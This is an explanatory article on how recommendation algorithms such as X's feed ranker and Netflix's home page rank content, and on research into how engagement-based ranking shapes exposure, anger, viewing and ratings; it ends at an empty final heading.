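# How recommendation algorithms steer what people consume, what they think and which issues get attention

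## How a feed is ranked and what counts as a nudge

A recommender system is software that selects and orders items for a user, usually by predicting how that user will respond. Such systems fill the home pages of video services, the product rows of online shops, the front screens of news apps and most social media feeds. The older kind of social media feed is chronological, showing posts from the accounts a user follows, newest first. In an algorithmic feed, a recommender system orders the posts and can add some from accounts the user doesn't follow.

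Platforms rank feeds using engagement, their record of clicks, watch time, likes, replies and shares. Over the past 25 years engineers have learned to extract much more information from that record. *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (Aridor, Chou and colleagues, 2026) traces the methods from comparisons between items, common around 2001, to matrix factorisation and then to neural networks that read a user's history as a sequence. Matrix factorisation reduces every user and every item to a short list of numbers and checks how well the lists match. At Netflix, which employed all of these researchers, recommendations account for about 80% of viewing, a figure that dates from a 2015 paper. Subscribers watched nearly 97 billion hours in the first half of 2026.

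### One refresh, step by step

The social network X, formerly Twitter, offers the best public view of how a feed is ranked, because it released much of its ranking code in March 2023 and a newer system in 2026. When a user opens the "For You" feed, there are far too many posts to score them all, so the system first gathers candidates. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (Li and Gao, 2026) reconstructs the 2023 version, which gathered roughly 1,500 posts, about half of them from accounts the user followed. The system found the other half by looking for communities with similar interests and, as X documents in its code repository, by searching a map of which users had interacted with which posts.

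A simple statistical model, the "light ranker", then narrowed the pool. The remaining posts went to the "heavy ranker", a neural network that used several thousand features of each post to estimate separately how likely the user was to reply to it, repost it, like it, click through to the author's profile, watch the video or react negatively. *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (2021), a study from inside the company, describes the kinds of input, including the post's topic, whether it has an image, the user's own history, how the author's earlier posts were received, and how often the user and the author have interacted. The models learn from users' past behavior to predict reactions, but they do not estimate whether a post is accurate or whether the user will be glad to have read it.

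The system then combines the probabilities into one score per post, sorts the posts by score, and applies filters and corrections. According to the company's 2023 description, quoted in *Twitter's Recommendation Algorithm*, these removed posts from blocked accounts and posts the user had already seen.

X's 2026 system still scores posts by a weighted sum of predictions, but a transformer, the type of neural network behind language models, now makes those predictions. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, JOPR's walk-through of the code, describes how the system starts with a few thousand candidate posts, each with about sixty predictions, then selects 50 and shows 35. The other 15 are spares for posts that fail a final visibility check. After computing the sum, the system adjusts the scores. A second post by the same author keeps 62.5% of its score and a third keeps 43.75%, so that one prolific account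 cannot fill the screen. Posts from accounts the user doesn't follow keep 75%. A user who refreshes within three minutes may get a feed drawn from the same scored pool, so it can look familiar.

### The score

The core of the ranking is a weighted sum:

score = Σ (weight × predicted probability of each action)

The symbol Σ means "add up over all the actions". In this example, two posts compete for the top of one user's feed. One is a holiday photo, which is easy to like but hard to discuss. The other is a question about a bus route, which few people will like but more will answer. The probabilities below are invented. The weights come from a list that Twitter published in 2023 and X has since replaced: 13.5 for a reply, 1.0 for a repost and 0.5 for a like.

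The photo scores (0.5 × 0.30) + (1.0 × 0.05) + (13.5 × 0.01) = 0.335. The question scores (0.5 × 0.05) + (1.0 × 0.01) + (13.5 × 0.04) = 0.575, so it ranks above the photo even though the user is six times as likely to like the photo. Almost all of the question's score comes from the 4% chance of a reply.

| Post | Chance of a like | Chance of a repost | Chance of a reply | Score with reply weight 13.5 | Score with reply weight 5.0 |
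|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holiday photo | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.335 | 0.250 |
| Bus question | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.575 | 0.235 |

In the last column, the reply weight drops to 5.0, the value X published in August 2026, while the other two weights stay the same, and the photo now ranks first. The order flips at a reply weight of 5.5, with no change in the posts, the user or the predictions.

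The new weights introduced in August barely changed the order of posts in Li and Gao's simulation, which used posts about the 2024 US election. The rank correlation between the old and new orderings was 0.995, where 1 would mean an identical order. Posts that draw one kind of reaction often draw the others too, which is probably why most pairs of posts stayed in the same order. The simulated ranker did not account for who was viewing a post, so the result does not show how much individual feeds changed.

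Li and Gao also make a useful distinction between the formula's predictions and its weights. Data can show that a predicted 4% chance of a reply is wrong, but counting a reply 27 times as much as a like is the platform's judgment. Under the 2023 weights, a post that lost one percentage point of reply probability needed 27 more points of like probability to keep the same score.

In the 2026 code, a user's report of a post has a weight of −234 and a like has a weight of 0.5. JOPR explains that the weights multiply the predicted probability that this particular viewer will report or like the post, and that the formula does not count reports other people have already made. People often misread the weights, as in the claim that one report cancels 468 likes. Reports are so rare that they need a huge weight to affect the score at all. A predicted one-in-ten-thousand chance of a report subtracts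 0.0234, about as much as a 5% chance of a like adds.

A post's score also doesn't translate directly into an audience. Twitter's 2023 code multiplied the scores of paying subscribers' posts by two to four. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, warned in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?* that the posts' reach might have less than doubled or more than quadrupled, because reach depends on how users respond and how the system then reacts to them. Only Twitter could know the actual effect, and only if it had run an experiment to measure it.

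Published weights also go out of date quickly. Narayanan noted that Twitter kept them in a separate file because engineers adjust them so often, and that the company had already revised the public list once by the time he wrote. *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?*, from NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, reports that a reply counted as much as 27 reposts at first release; the 13.5 in the example is the later figure. Peter Mick, an X user who reads each release of the code, reported in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE* (December 2026) that X had raised the penalty for a predicted "not interested" four times since August, from 43.2 to 55.72, and that a like now weighed 0.708.

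### Nudges and hypernudges

The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein gave the word "nudge" its technical meaning in a 2008 book of that name. They call the way someone lays out a set of options "choice architecture". *‘Hypernudge’* (Yeung, 2016) quotes their definition of a nudge as any aspect of that layout that alters behaviour predictably "without forbidding any options or significantly changing their economic incentives". In their standard example, a cafeteria manager puts the fruit in front of the chocolate cake. More people take the fruit, although the cake is still there at the same price.

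Yeung, a legal scholar, argued that systems built on large amounts of personal data turn the nudge from a mild device into a strong one, which she named the hypernudge. She compared a speed hump with Google Maps. The hump is a fixed nudge that slows ambulances along with everyone else. Google Maps suggests a route, and if the driver ignores it, the app works out another from the car's new position and live traffic. A hypernudge is personalised in this way and keeps changing in response to the individual and to trends across the population, while the operator collects data from every step. It can also reach far more people, since a change at Facebook can affect millions at once, while a speed hump affects a car or two at a time.

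The Netflix home page comes close to a textbook nudge. About 7,000 titles are available in the United States, and the page arranges a personal selection of them in rows. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues, 2026) reports that most users engage with recommendations in the top left corner, the first five titles of the first five rows, which hold 25 titles in all. A subscriber can search for any other title and pay nothing extra. The pattern does not by itself prove that position drives choice, because the system fills that corner with the titles each person was most likely to watch anyway. Zielnicki and colleagues devote much of their paper to separating the effect of position from that of existing preferences.

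A social media feed fits the definition of a nudge less well. It shows the user 35 of a few thousand candidate posts. The user can look up the rest, but only if they know those posts exist, which is a bit like a cafeteria keeping the cake in a back room and serving it on request. When a platform's rules remove a post altogether, that isn't a nudge, because the user no longer has the option of seeing it.

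Intention is a harder problem. Yeung describes hypernudges as "intentionally designed" to influence the user's decisions in directions the designer prefers. Parts of X's ranking meet that description. Somebody decided to multiply subscribers' scores and, in the 2026 version, to raise the reply weight from 5 to 20 for original posts between people who follow each other. But nobody at X decided that this user should see a bus question above a holiday photo. Engineers set the value of a reply, and the order followed from that value and from records of past behaviour. Much of what a feed promotes is selected this way, and its designers may learn which way it pushes users only by measuring the effect afterwards.

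Yeung could answer that the commercial aim is enough to count as direction, since she reads Google's search ranking as steering traffic to increase the use of Google's own services. This is a plausible account of motive, but it leaves open which subjects, tones and political views will rise when a company ranks for engagement, and the company may not know either. Thaler and Sunstein's definition is broader on this point. It requires only a predictable effect on behaviour, so an ordering that nobody planned in detail can still be a nudge.

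A feed without a recommendation algorithm still influences what people see, because some item has to come first. A chronological feed favours frequent and recent posters, and a list sorted by popularity favours what is already popular. So the claim that a feed steers people only makes sense relative to a specific alternative feed.

### Exposure, behaviour, preference and opinion

Arguments about recommender systems often confuse four effects: exposure, behaviour, preference and opinion. Suppose a user who mostly watches cooking videos gets a clip in her feed attacking a plan to charge drivers for entering the city centre. The clip's appearance on her screen is exposure, and her watching it to the end is behaviour. If a month later she wants more clips of that kind, and would pick them when free to choose, her preference has changed. If she now thinks the charge is a bad idea, her opinion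 has changed.

Any of these can happen without the next. People scroll past most of what they see. They also watch things they would rather not have watched, which Narayanan compares to drivers slowing down to stare at a crash. He was therefore pleased that Twitter's 2023 formula included no prediction of lingering. The 2026 formula includes one, with a weight of 0.004 for each predicted second. Our cook may enjoy angry clips about traffic for years without changing her view of the charge.

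The ranking formula uses predicted behaviour to allocate exposure, and does not deal with preferences or opinions. Platforms can log enormous amounts of data on both exposure and behaviour. To find out about preferences or opinions, researchers generally have to ask people or watch what they choose after the recommendations are removed, which is slower and much more expensive. Strong evidence that a feed changes what people see is therefore easy to get, but it is only weak evidence that the feed changes what they think.

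### How to read an experiment

A randomised experiment measures the effect of a change to a feed by letting chance decide who gets which version. With enough people, the groups match on average in taste, age, politics and everything else, so a later difference larger than chance would produce is an effect of the version. Comparing heavy users with light users tells us little about the feed's effect, because the two groups differed before they opened the app. Aridor and colleagues report, for example, that Netflix ran a holdback experiment on 8.56 million subscribers for 60 days in early 2025, in which one group stayed on a frozen recommender while the other received every update. The difference between the groups measures the effect of those updates, but not the effect of having recommendations, because both groups had them.

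Studies measure outcomes on different scales, so researchers often convert effects into standard deviations (SD), which measure how much people differ on an outcome. Suppose people rate a political party from 0 to 100 and their ratings have an SD of 20 points. An effect of 0.1 SD is then 2 points. If the ratings follow a bell curve, that would move a person from the middle of the population to just ahead of 54% of it. An effect of 0.5 SD would move the same person ahead of 69%, and an effect of 0.02 SD would hardly be visible.

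These are averages, so a shift of 0.1 SD may mean that everybody moved a little, or that one person in ten moved a full SD and the others did not move. Every estimate also has a margin of error, which matters most when a study reports no effect. A margin from −0.02 to 0.02 SD rules out anything but a tiny average change, while one from −0.3 to 0.3 SD rules out very little.

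## What ranking for engagement selects

People often do things they would rather not do, and a system that learns from their behaviour learns those things too. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares a platform to a party host. A guest has eaten nearly a whole bowl of potato chips without thinking about it. The host might conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, while the guest hopes somebody will take it away. If the bowl had held salad, the guest would probably have welcomed a refill, but the host can't tell the two cases apart just by seeing an empty bowl.

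Kleinberg and colleagues turned this into a mathematical model of a feed. They assumed a platform that tries to make its users happy and ignores advertising revenue, so it fails them only because it uses engagement to measure happiness.

### One more video

The model treats the user as two decision-makers. The impulsive one, "system 1", reacts to whatever is on the screen. The considered one, "system 2", has a sense of how much of the feed is worth watching. When an item grabs system 1, the user moves straight on to the next item, whatever system 2 would prefer. System 2 gets to decide whether to leave only when an item fails to grab system 1. The model needs four quantities:

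- v is the average value of an item to system 2, for as long as system 2 is still interested.
- q is the probability, after each item, that system 2 wants another one.
- p is the probability that an item grabs system 1. Kleinberg and colleagues call this the content's "moreishness".
- W is the value of whatever else the user could do in the time it takes to watch one item.

System 2 wants 1/(1 − q) items on average. After that, each further item costs the user W and gives nothing back, but the user can't leave until an item fails to grab system 1. That takes another p/(1 − p) items on average. So:

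expected session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

expected net value to the user = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

System 2 also decides whether to open the app at all, based on how sessions tend to go. If the net value would be negative, the user stays away and both quantities are zero.

The table illustrates this with invented numbers. W is 1 and v is 1.5, so the user gains half a unit from every item system 2 wants.

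| Feed | Moreishness (p) | Items system 2 wants | Items the user watches | Net value to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0 | 10 | 10 | 5 |
| More moreish | 0.5 | 10 | 11 | 4 |
| Much more moreish | 0.8 | 10 | 14 | 1 |
| Extremely moreish | 0.9 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Interesting for longer | 0 | 14 | 14 | 7 |

The platform sees only how many items the user watches, so an experiment that raises the number from 10 to 14 looks equally successful whether the user gains two units of value or loses four. If the platform keeps making the feed more moreish (harder to stop watching), sessions lengthen until the app is no longer worth opening, and the user quits entirely. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when the platform can vary only moreishness, the setting with the longest sessions leaves the user with a net value of exactly zero.

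Engagement can also be a misleading guide to what people value even when they aren't acting on impulse. A long series of instructional videos keeps people watching when one short video would have told them what they needed. But engagement is a nearly perfect guide if no content is very hard to stop watching or reading and all of it is about equally valuable. Gripping material is often better material, and in those intermediate cases a platform that optimizes for engagement helps its users up to a point and harms them beyond it.

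The model proves that a well-meaning platform can fail its users in this way, but it can't show how often real platforms do. It also assumes that system 2's preferences are the user's true preferences.

### Asking users about their own feeds

For *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (2025), Milli, Carroll and colleagues recruited 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement ranking had picked for each person and hid them so that participants couldn't read ahead. The researchers also collected the ten newest tweets from the accounts the person followed. Participants went through both sets in random order. For each tweet, they rated the emotions its author expressed and the emotions they felt, and said whether they wanted Twitter to show them tweets like it. For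 political tweets, they also judged whether the author was hostile to the opposing side and how the tweet made them feel about each side.

The engagement-ranked tweets sounded angrier than those in the chronological set, by 0.47 SD, and readers felt angrier by 0.27 SD. Among political tweets alone, the differences were 0.75 and 0.37 SD. Hostility to political opponents was 0.24 SD higher, and readers felt 0.17 SD worse about the other side. They also felt slightly happier, by 0.12 SD.

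Overall, participants wanted the engagement-ranked tweets a little more than the chronological ones, by 0.06 standard deviations (SD). But they wanted the political tweets in the engagement ranking less than those in the chronological feed, by 0.18 SD. In Twitter's own experiments, people spent more time on the site with the engagement ranking than with a chronological feed.

A chronological feed already reflects whom people choose to follow, so those choices can't explain the extra anger in the ranked feed. On politics, the ranking also seems to have worked against people's wishes, because their answers about what they wanted to see make it unlikely that they liked the angriest political tweets best. The extra anger alone wouldn't prove this, since people might prefer angry tweets.

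Milli and colleagues built a third feed for each user from the same twenty or so tweets, keeping the ten that the user most wanted. Its tweets expressed less anger and were less partisan than those in the engagement-ranked feed, and they left readers happier. The sample was younger and more Democratic than Twitter's users overall. Participants also reported their reactions to each tweet right after reading it, so the results don't show whether the bad feeling lasted.

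### Replying to posts people dislike

In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (*Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, August 2026), Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues compared X's feed with the values people hold in general. These values are steadier than what somebody wants from the next tweet, which may depend on their mood. The study covers 715 active American users, with quotas for ethnicity, gender and party. The team collected their feeds through a browser extension in September and October 2024.

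Participants completed a questionnaire built on the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's list of 19 basic values, which include tradition, caring, humility and hedonism. A language model trained on human judgements labelled the values each post expressed. Among posts from accounts each participant followed, the researchers then measured which values made a post more likely to reach the "For You" feed.

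A rank correlation is 0 when two orderings are unrelated and negative when they tend to run in opposite directions. Participants' own values had a rank correlation of 0.30 with the values in posts from accounts they followed, but −0.15 with the values that the ranking promoted. People had picked accounts that broadly suited them, and the ranking then tilted the selection towards values they cared about less. The tilt was slight, and participants did not notice it. On average, they believed that the feed promoted values a little closer to their own than chance would.

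The mismatch was much larger for Democrats than for Republicans, and in a second, preregistered study it disappeared for Republicans altogether.

| Correlation with users' own values | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Values the feed promoted | −0.23 | −0.04 |
| Values the feed promoted, second study | −0.20 | 0.04 |
| Values in posts they reposted | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Values in posts they liked | 0.25 | 0.22 |
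| Values in posts they replied to | −0.07 | 0.06 |

Epstein and colleagues think replies explain much of this. People mostly like and repost things they agree with, but they often reply in order to argue. Replies made up 6.8% of the participants' engagement, yet the 2023 formula gave them 27 times the weight of likes. If a Democrat argues with a post she dislikes, the system may learn to show her more posts like it, and she may argue with those too.

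The explanation is plausible, but the data behind it are thin. Epstein and colleagues recorded 961 usable reactions from 149 people over 24 hours, and if 6.8% of those were replies, there were about 65 of them. The Democrats' replies were also much less at odds with their values than their feeds were, so their own arguing probably doesn't fully explain the mismatch. They also point to a second influence, the reactions of everybody else on X. The posts that drew the most engagement across the platform fitted Republicans' values better than Democrats'. The researchers observed feeds without altering them, and they say the mechanism still needs a causal test.

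Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, agreed about replies. In a post responding to the study, quoted in 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026), Bier wrote that the reply predictor had been the largest contributor to "ragebait" and that the company knew it. Bier also said that X gave the predictor a 15-fold boost for friends' posts in July 2026 and that this cut ragebait by an order of magnitude. The weights in X's published code show a smaller increase for such posts, from 5 to 20. The feeds in the study date from well before the change.

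### Taking the toxic posts away

Neither of these studies shows that hostile posts cause engagement, because such posts might simply be about subjects that people find absorbing. Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2025) tested the causal claim in *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media* by hiding such posts. In the summer of 2022 they recruited 742 people, mostly through Twitter advertisements, to install a browser extension. After two weeks of recording, the extension hid toxic text on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube for a randomly chosen half of the participants for six weeks.

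A classifier scored each post and comment for toxicity, meaning text rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough that it might drive somebody out of a discussion. The extension hid anything that scored above 0.3, roughly the level at which three in ten people would call the text toxic. This removed 7% of what the treated users would have seen and lowered the average toxicity by 73%. The extension worked inside the user's browser, so the platforms could not detect it and their rankings did not adjust.

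An index of engagement fell by only 0.054 SD, but parts of it matter commercially. Users spent 9% less time on Facebook, or 1.3 minutes a day, and saw 27% fewer advertisements there and 6% fewer on Twitter. They spent 1.8 minutes a day more on other sites, mainly other social media such as Reddit. The toxicity of their own posts and comments also fell, by 30% on Facebook and 25% on Twitter.

The control group lost no posts, so some of the fall might have come from removing posts of any kind from a feed tuned for engagement. A second experiment with 4,120 people makes this less likely to be the whole explanation. The researchers showed some participants more toxic posts than others and let everyone open the comments if they wanted to, for no extra pay. Those who saw more toxic posts were 6.1 percentage points more likely to open the comments, an increase of 18%.

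The same participants named the payment they would need to read similar posts again. There were signs that they wanted more money to read a hateful post than a neutral one, which suggests that reading it made them worse off. Swearing made no difference to the payment they asked for, and they found the post with swearing more entertaining than the clean version. So a ranker that rewards posts for getting people to open the comments would promote both hateful posts and posts with swearing, although people seem to mind only the hateful ones.

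### Unreliable news and the weighted sum

Li and Gao looked for the part of X's ranking that helps unreliable news spread. They sorted tweets about the 2024 US election by the reputation of the websites they linked to, and compared tweets with the same total engagement. Replies made up 33% of the replies, reposts and quotes for tweets linking to low-credibility sites, compared with 46% for tweets linking to mainstream outlets. When a ranking adds up weighted predictions of engagement, enough predicted likes and reposts can make up for fewer replies.

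To test whether this matters, Li and Gao rebuilt the ranker and changed only the rule that combines its predictions. Under one alternative, a tweet kept its full score only if the ranker predicted enough replies and quotes. This lowered the low-credibility tweets' share of total exposure by 3 to 8%, depending on the threshold. Changing the weights was much less effective. Of the 2,083 sets of weights they tried, 74% shifted exposure towards the low-credibility tweets, and the weights X published in August 2026 made no clear difference.

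The simulation shows that low-credibility tweets do better under a weighted sum than under a threshold, but it does not show that X favours false news. On the real platform, these tweets received on average only about a third as many impressions as mainstream ones. Only 2.2% of the tweets linked to a site on either of the researchers' lists, and a website's reputation is only a rough guide to whether a particular story is true.

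Li and Gao also classify replies as thoughtful because reading a post and writing an answer takes effort. But angry replies take effort too, and in the study by Epstein and colleagues, participants' replies fitted their values less well than their likes and reposts did. A ranking that required replies might well show people fewer links to unreliable sites but more arguments.

### What engagement gets right

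Engagement still provides a lot of information about what people want. Likes and reposts matched users' values fairly well on X, and Twitter's engagement ranking was slightly better than a chronological feed at picking tweets that people wanted overall. Economists have traditionally trusted what people do over what they say, because survey answers can be poor predictors of behaviour and people may give the answer they think is expected. Platforms also have a practical reason to rely on behaviour, because they have data on it for every user but few survey answers, which makes stated preferences harder to predict.

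*Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* (Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues, 2023) compared a recommender that predicted which news article a person would actually want to read with one that predicted which they would ideally want to read. The 6,488 participants reacted to 42 articles and then received a single recommendation, either from one of these systems or at random. Both systems did better than the random choice on every measure, including whether people felt better off.

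For 2,504 participants, the two systems would have recommended different articles. The "ideal" system was more likely to suggest personal finance tips, while the "actual" system was more likely to suggest a story about a paternity scandal. Of those who got the "actual" recommendation, 52% chose to read it, compared with 40% of those who got the "ideal" one. All participants then had to read the recommended article, whatever they had chosen. On a seven-point scale, readers of the "actual" articles enjoyed them more (4.02 compared with 3.52) but felt less improved by them (3.20 compared with 3.91). People in the "ideal" group were willing to pay about 19% more for the service and were slightly more inclined to use it again.

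This is good evidence that people can distinguish what they enjoy from what they think is good for them, but it doesn't settle which a feed should follow. The lower enjoyment suggests that the ideal preferences were partly aspirations. One article in a paid study also can't show whether people would still open the app after a month of finance tips.

Stated preferences have biases of their own. The feed that Milli and colleagues built from users' stated preferences was less hostile than the engagement-ranked one almost entirely because it dropped tweets from the other side and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side stayed about as common. People apparently still prefer their own side when they reflect, although with only twenty tweets to choose from, users may not have had many civil ones from their opponents. Ziv Epstein, who led the study of values on X, told 404 Media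 that a feed showing people only content in line with their values would be "a very scary and dark reality".

People may also be wrong about what they would miss. In *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues (2026) hid toxic posts on Facebook, X and Reddit for six weeks in an experiment with 664 people. Symptoms of anxiety and depression rose by 0.15 SD and were still elevated six weeks later. Hiding a similar number of harmless posts at random had no such effect. Loneliness rose by 0.34 SD, and the harm was greater for people who saw more posts from peers and fewer from big accounts. The researchers suggest that users also learn from hostile posts what people in their own circle are arguing about. In the terms of the model by Kleinberg and colleagues, some toxic posts may be both moreish and valuable, so a platform that removed them would also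 take away something of value to users.

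## How recommendations change what people consume

A good recommender shows people things they were likely to choose anyway, so its recommendations may change little about what they watch, read or buy. To measure a recommendation's effect, researchers have to work out what the same person would have done without it.

A recommendation can make someone aware of an item, signal that they would probably like it, or shift their own judgement towards a displayed rating. Experiments have partly separated these effects.

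### Noticing a film and hearing that it is good

MovieLens is a non-commercial website that recommends films but doesn't stream them. Aridor, Kluver and colleagues (2022), in *The Economics of Recommender Systems*, followed more than 1,000 of its users for six months. For each user, they randomly divided the 750 films that the system ranked highest into three groups. The site recommended films only from the first group. In regular surveys, the researchers asked users how good they expected films from the first and second groups to be, which brought the second group to mind without endorsing it. Films in the third group, the control, appeared in neither the recommendations nor the surveys.

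Users watched 1.2% of the control films, 1.4% of the films that appeared only in surveys and 3.0% of the recommended films. Reminding users that a film existed therefore had little effect, while recommending it more than doubled the chance that they watched it.

The researchers attribute most of the difference to information. A recommendation raised users' likelihood of opening a film's details page by 4.5 percentage points, from 1.2%, while a survey question made no difference. When users were unsure about a film, a recommendation also moved their expectations towards the site's own prediction. *The Informational Role of Online Recommendations*, a 2024 version of the study, adds that information mattered most for less experienced users. However, a survey question may be less noticeable than a place among the site's recommendations, so attention could explain part of the gap.

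*Beyond the Stars* (Bohren, Hakimov and Santos-Pinto, 2025) reports a large online experiment on product ratings. When consumers agreed about which product was better, ratings steered them towards it and left them better off. When tastes differed, ratings did not help, but algorithmic recommendations did. An average score is more useful for choosing a kettle than for predicting whether a particular person will enjoy a horror film.

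### The pull of a displayed rating

People's estimates tend to move towards a number they have just seen, even an irrelevant one. Psychologists call this anchoring. In an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, the number that came up on a wheel of fortune influenced people's guesses about how many African countries belonged to the United Nations.

Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues (2011), in *Recommender Systems, Consumer Preferences, and Anchoring Effects*, tested whether a predicted rating works in the same way. They showed 206 people the same episode of a little-known situation comedy and asked them to rate it from one to five stars. Most participants also saw a made-up rating of either 1.5 or 4.5, presented as a recommender system's prediction for them. Some participants read that the system was still in its early stages and that its prediction was tentative. The table gives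 the average ratings. People who saw no prediction gave the episode an average of 3.22.

| When participants saw the prediction | Prediction of 1.5 | Prediction of 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Before the episode | 2.78 | 3.48 |
| After the episode | 2.88 | 3.43 |
| Before the episode, from a system "in its early stages" | 2.83 | 3.08 |

Changing the predicted rating people saw before the episode shifted their own ratings by 0.70 stars, or 0.71 SD. The effect was about as large when they saw the prediction only after watching, too late to affect their experience of the programme, so it seems to have changed the rating they gave. Trust mattered too, because the difference shrank to 0.25 stars, too small to rule out chance, when the system sounded unreliable.

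In a second experiment, a working recommender predicted how much each of 197 people would like a programme they hadn't seen. The researchers showed some participants the true prediction, some a prediction raised by 1.5 stars, some a prediction lowered by 1.5 stars, and the rest no prediction. On average, people who saw the raised prediction rated the programme 0.40 stars above the true prediction, and those who saw the lowered one rated it 0.12 stars below. Showing the true prediction had no effect compared with showing none.

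A third experiment, with 61 people, used jokes and shifted the displayed ratings by 0.5, 1 or 1.5 stars in either direction. On average, participants' own ratings moved by 0.35 stars for every star of shift, in a roughly straight line. The effect varied a great deal between people, and some people's ratings moved slightly away from the displayed number.

All of these are ratings, and a higher rating does not prove that somebody will watch a second episode. But many recommenders learn from ratings, so the distortion can get into their data. If a system wrongly predicts four stars and users then give ratings closer to four, the system also looks more accurate than it is. In later laboratory experiments, reported in *Reducing Recommender Systems Biases*, Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues found that showing predictions as graphics instead of numbers weakened the bias, although no design removed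 it.

### A bonus for being recommended

On MovieLens, researchers decided at random which films the site could recommend. Netflix normally picks titles to suit each subscriber's tastes. To separate the effect of its recommendations from those tastes, Zielnicki and colleagues built a model of how subscribers choose what to watch. They fitted it to the viewing of about two million American subscribers over 35 days in early 2025.

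Each day, a subscriber in the model either picks one title or watches nothing. Every title has a score for every subscriber:

score = match with the subscriber's tastes + recommendation bonus

The model works out the match from what the subscriber has watched before. It learns which titles resemble each other from viewing data alone, and it places *Despicable Me 4* close to *Sonic the Hedgehog 2* and a long way from the adult drama *A Man in Full*. The bonus applies only if Netflix recommends the title. Its size depends on the title and on where it appears, whether in the large banner at the top of the home page, among the first 25 titles or among the first 100. The model then turns the scores into probabilities:

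chance of watching a title = e^(its score) / (1 + Σ e^(score))

The sum runs over the whole catalogue, and the 1 stands for watching nothing. A title's chance of being watched therefore rises with its own score and falls as other titles' scores rise. The bonus covers both noticing a title and taking the recommendation as a sign of quality, two effects that the MovieLens experiment tried to separate.

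To estimate the bonus, Zielnicki and colleagues needed similar subscribers who had seen different recommendations. Netflix's system creates some of this variation by showing certain titles partly at random to learn how people respond. The researchers assume that, once they account for the data the recommender had on each subscriber, the remaining differences in its recommendations are effectively random.

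They also tested the model in a five-week experiment. Netflix showed eight groups of about a million subscribers more of one category, such as films or unscripted programmes, and less of everything else. The model's predicted shifts in viewing had a correlation of 0.86 with the actual shifts.

### Selection, exposure and targeting

Suppose Netflix recommends a horror film to the subscribers it expects to like it. They are far more likely to watch the film than average subscribers who don't get the recommendation. The counts below illustrate how much of that gap the recommendation causes. They are invented, but their proportions are close to the estimates by Zielnicki and colleagues.

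| Viewers out of 100 | Without the recommendation | With the recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Average users | 1 | 3 |
| Targeted users | 16 | 30 |

The gap between 1 viewer and 30 is 29 viewers. Selection accounts for 15 of them, because 16 targeted users would have watched the film without a recommendation, compared with 1 average user. Exposure accounts for 2, the number of viewers the recommendation adds among average users. Targeting accounts for the other 12, because the recommendation adds 14 viewers among targeted users, 12 more than among average users.

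Averaged across titles, selection makes up an estimated 51.3% of the gap, targeting 41.9% and exposure 6.8%. Recommending a title to an average user triples the chance that they will watch it, but exposure's share is small because that chance starts so low that tripling it adds few viewers.

The recommendation causes two of the three parts, which together make up 48.7% of the gap. The rest is selection, so even when Netflix recommends something to exactly the right people, about half of their extra viewing reflects tastes they already had.

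The division between selection and targeting depends partly on how the researchers built the model. They gave each title the same bonus for every subscriber, so in the model, targeted users respond more strongly only because they like the title more or have different alternatives. The model can't account for some subscribers trusting Netflix's suggestions more than others do. The experiment with the boosted categories is reassuring about the model's ability to predict what people would switch to, but it did not test the division between selection and targeting.

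The improvement in newer algorithms seems to come from better targeting. When Zielnicki and colleagues put matrix factorisation, the older method, into the model, the three parts were nearly equal in size. Targeting helps moderately popular titles the most. Nearly everybody is open to a big hit, so choosing its audience carefully gains little, and the most obscure titles may have audiences too small for the system to find.

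### Why 80% of viewing is not an 80% effect

Netflix's often-quoted figure that about 80% of viewing on the service comes from recommendations describes where people found what they watched. It includes viewing that would have happened anyway, as when a subscriber opens the app to watch a particular series and clicks on it in the top row instead of searching for it. It also includes films watched by subscribers who, without the recommendation, might have found a different film and enjoyed it just as much.

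Zielnicki and colleagues used their model to estimate what would happen if Netflix replaced its recommender. They measured engagement as the chance that a subscriber plays anything on a given day.

| Replacement for the current system | Change in engagement | Change in concentration of viewing |
|---|---|---|
| Titles chosen at random | −16% | −2.5% |
| The most popular titles for everyone | −12% | +42.5% |
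| Matrix factorisation | −4% | +37.5% |

The estimated losses are much smaller than 80%, but commercially large. Netflix estimated that replacing matrix factorisation with a popularity list would have cost it more than $1 billion in 2015. It estimated internally that going back to matrix factorisation would cost about the same amount.

The 16% is an estimate of the value of choosing titles well, because the simulation fills the same number of places on the home page with random titles. A title in one of those places still gets its bonus, and some random titles will happen to suit the person who sees them. Subscribers also keep the search box and the row for programmes they have already started, which the researchers do not count as recommendations. An empty page might cause Netflix a larger loss, but the researchers did not simulate one.

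The estimates could be off in either direction. Subscribers have learned to trust Netflix's recommendations, and in the simulation that trust carries over to a page of random titles, where it would probably fade. This makes the losses look too small. But the comparison used a basic, untuned version of matrix factorisation, and a well-tuned one might have lost less than 4%.

The last column of the table uses the Herfindahl–Hirschman index (HHI), which squares each title's share of viewing and adds the squares. If four titles each have a quarter of the viewing, the index is 0.25. If one has 70% and the others 10% each, it is 0.52. By this measure, the current system spreads viewing almost as widely as random recommendations would, while a popularity list or matrix factorisation would concentrate it on far fewer titles.

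### More variety for each person, less for everyone

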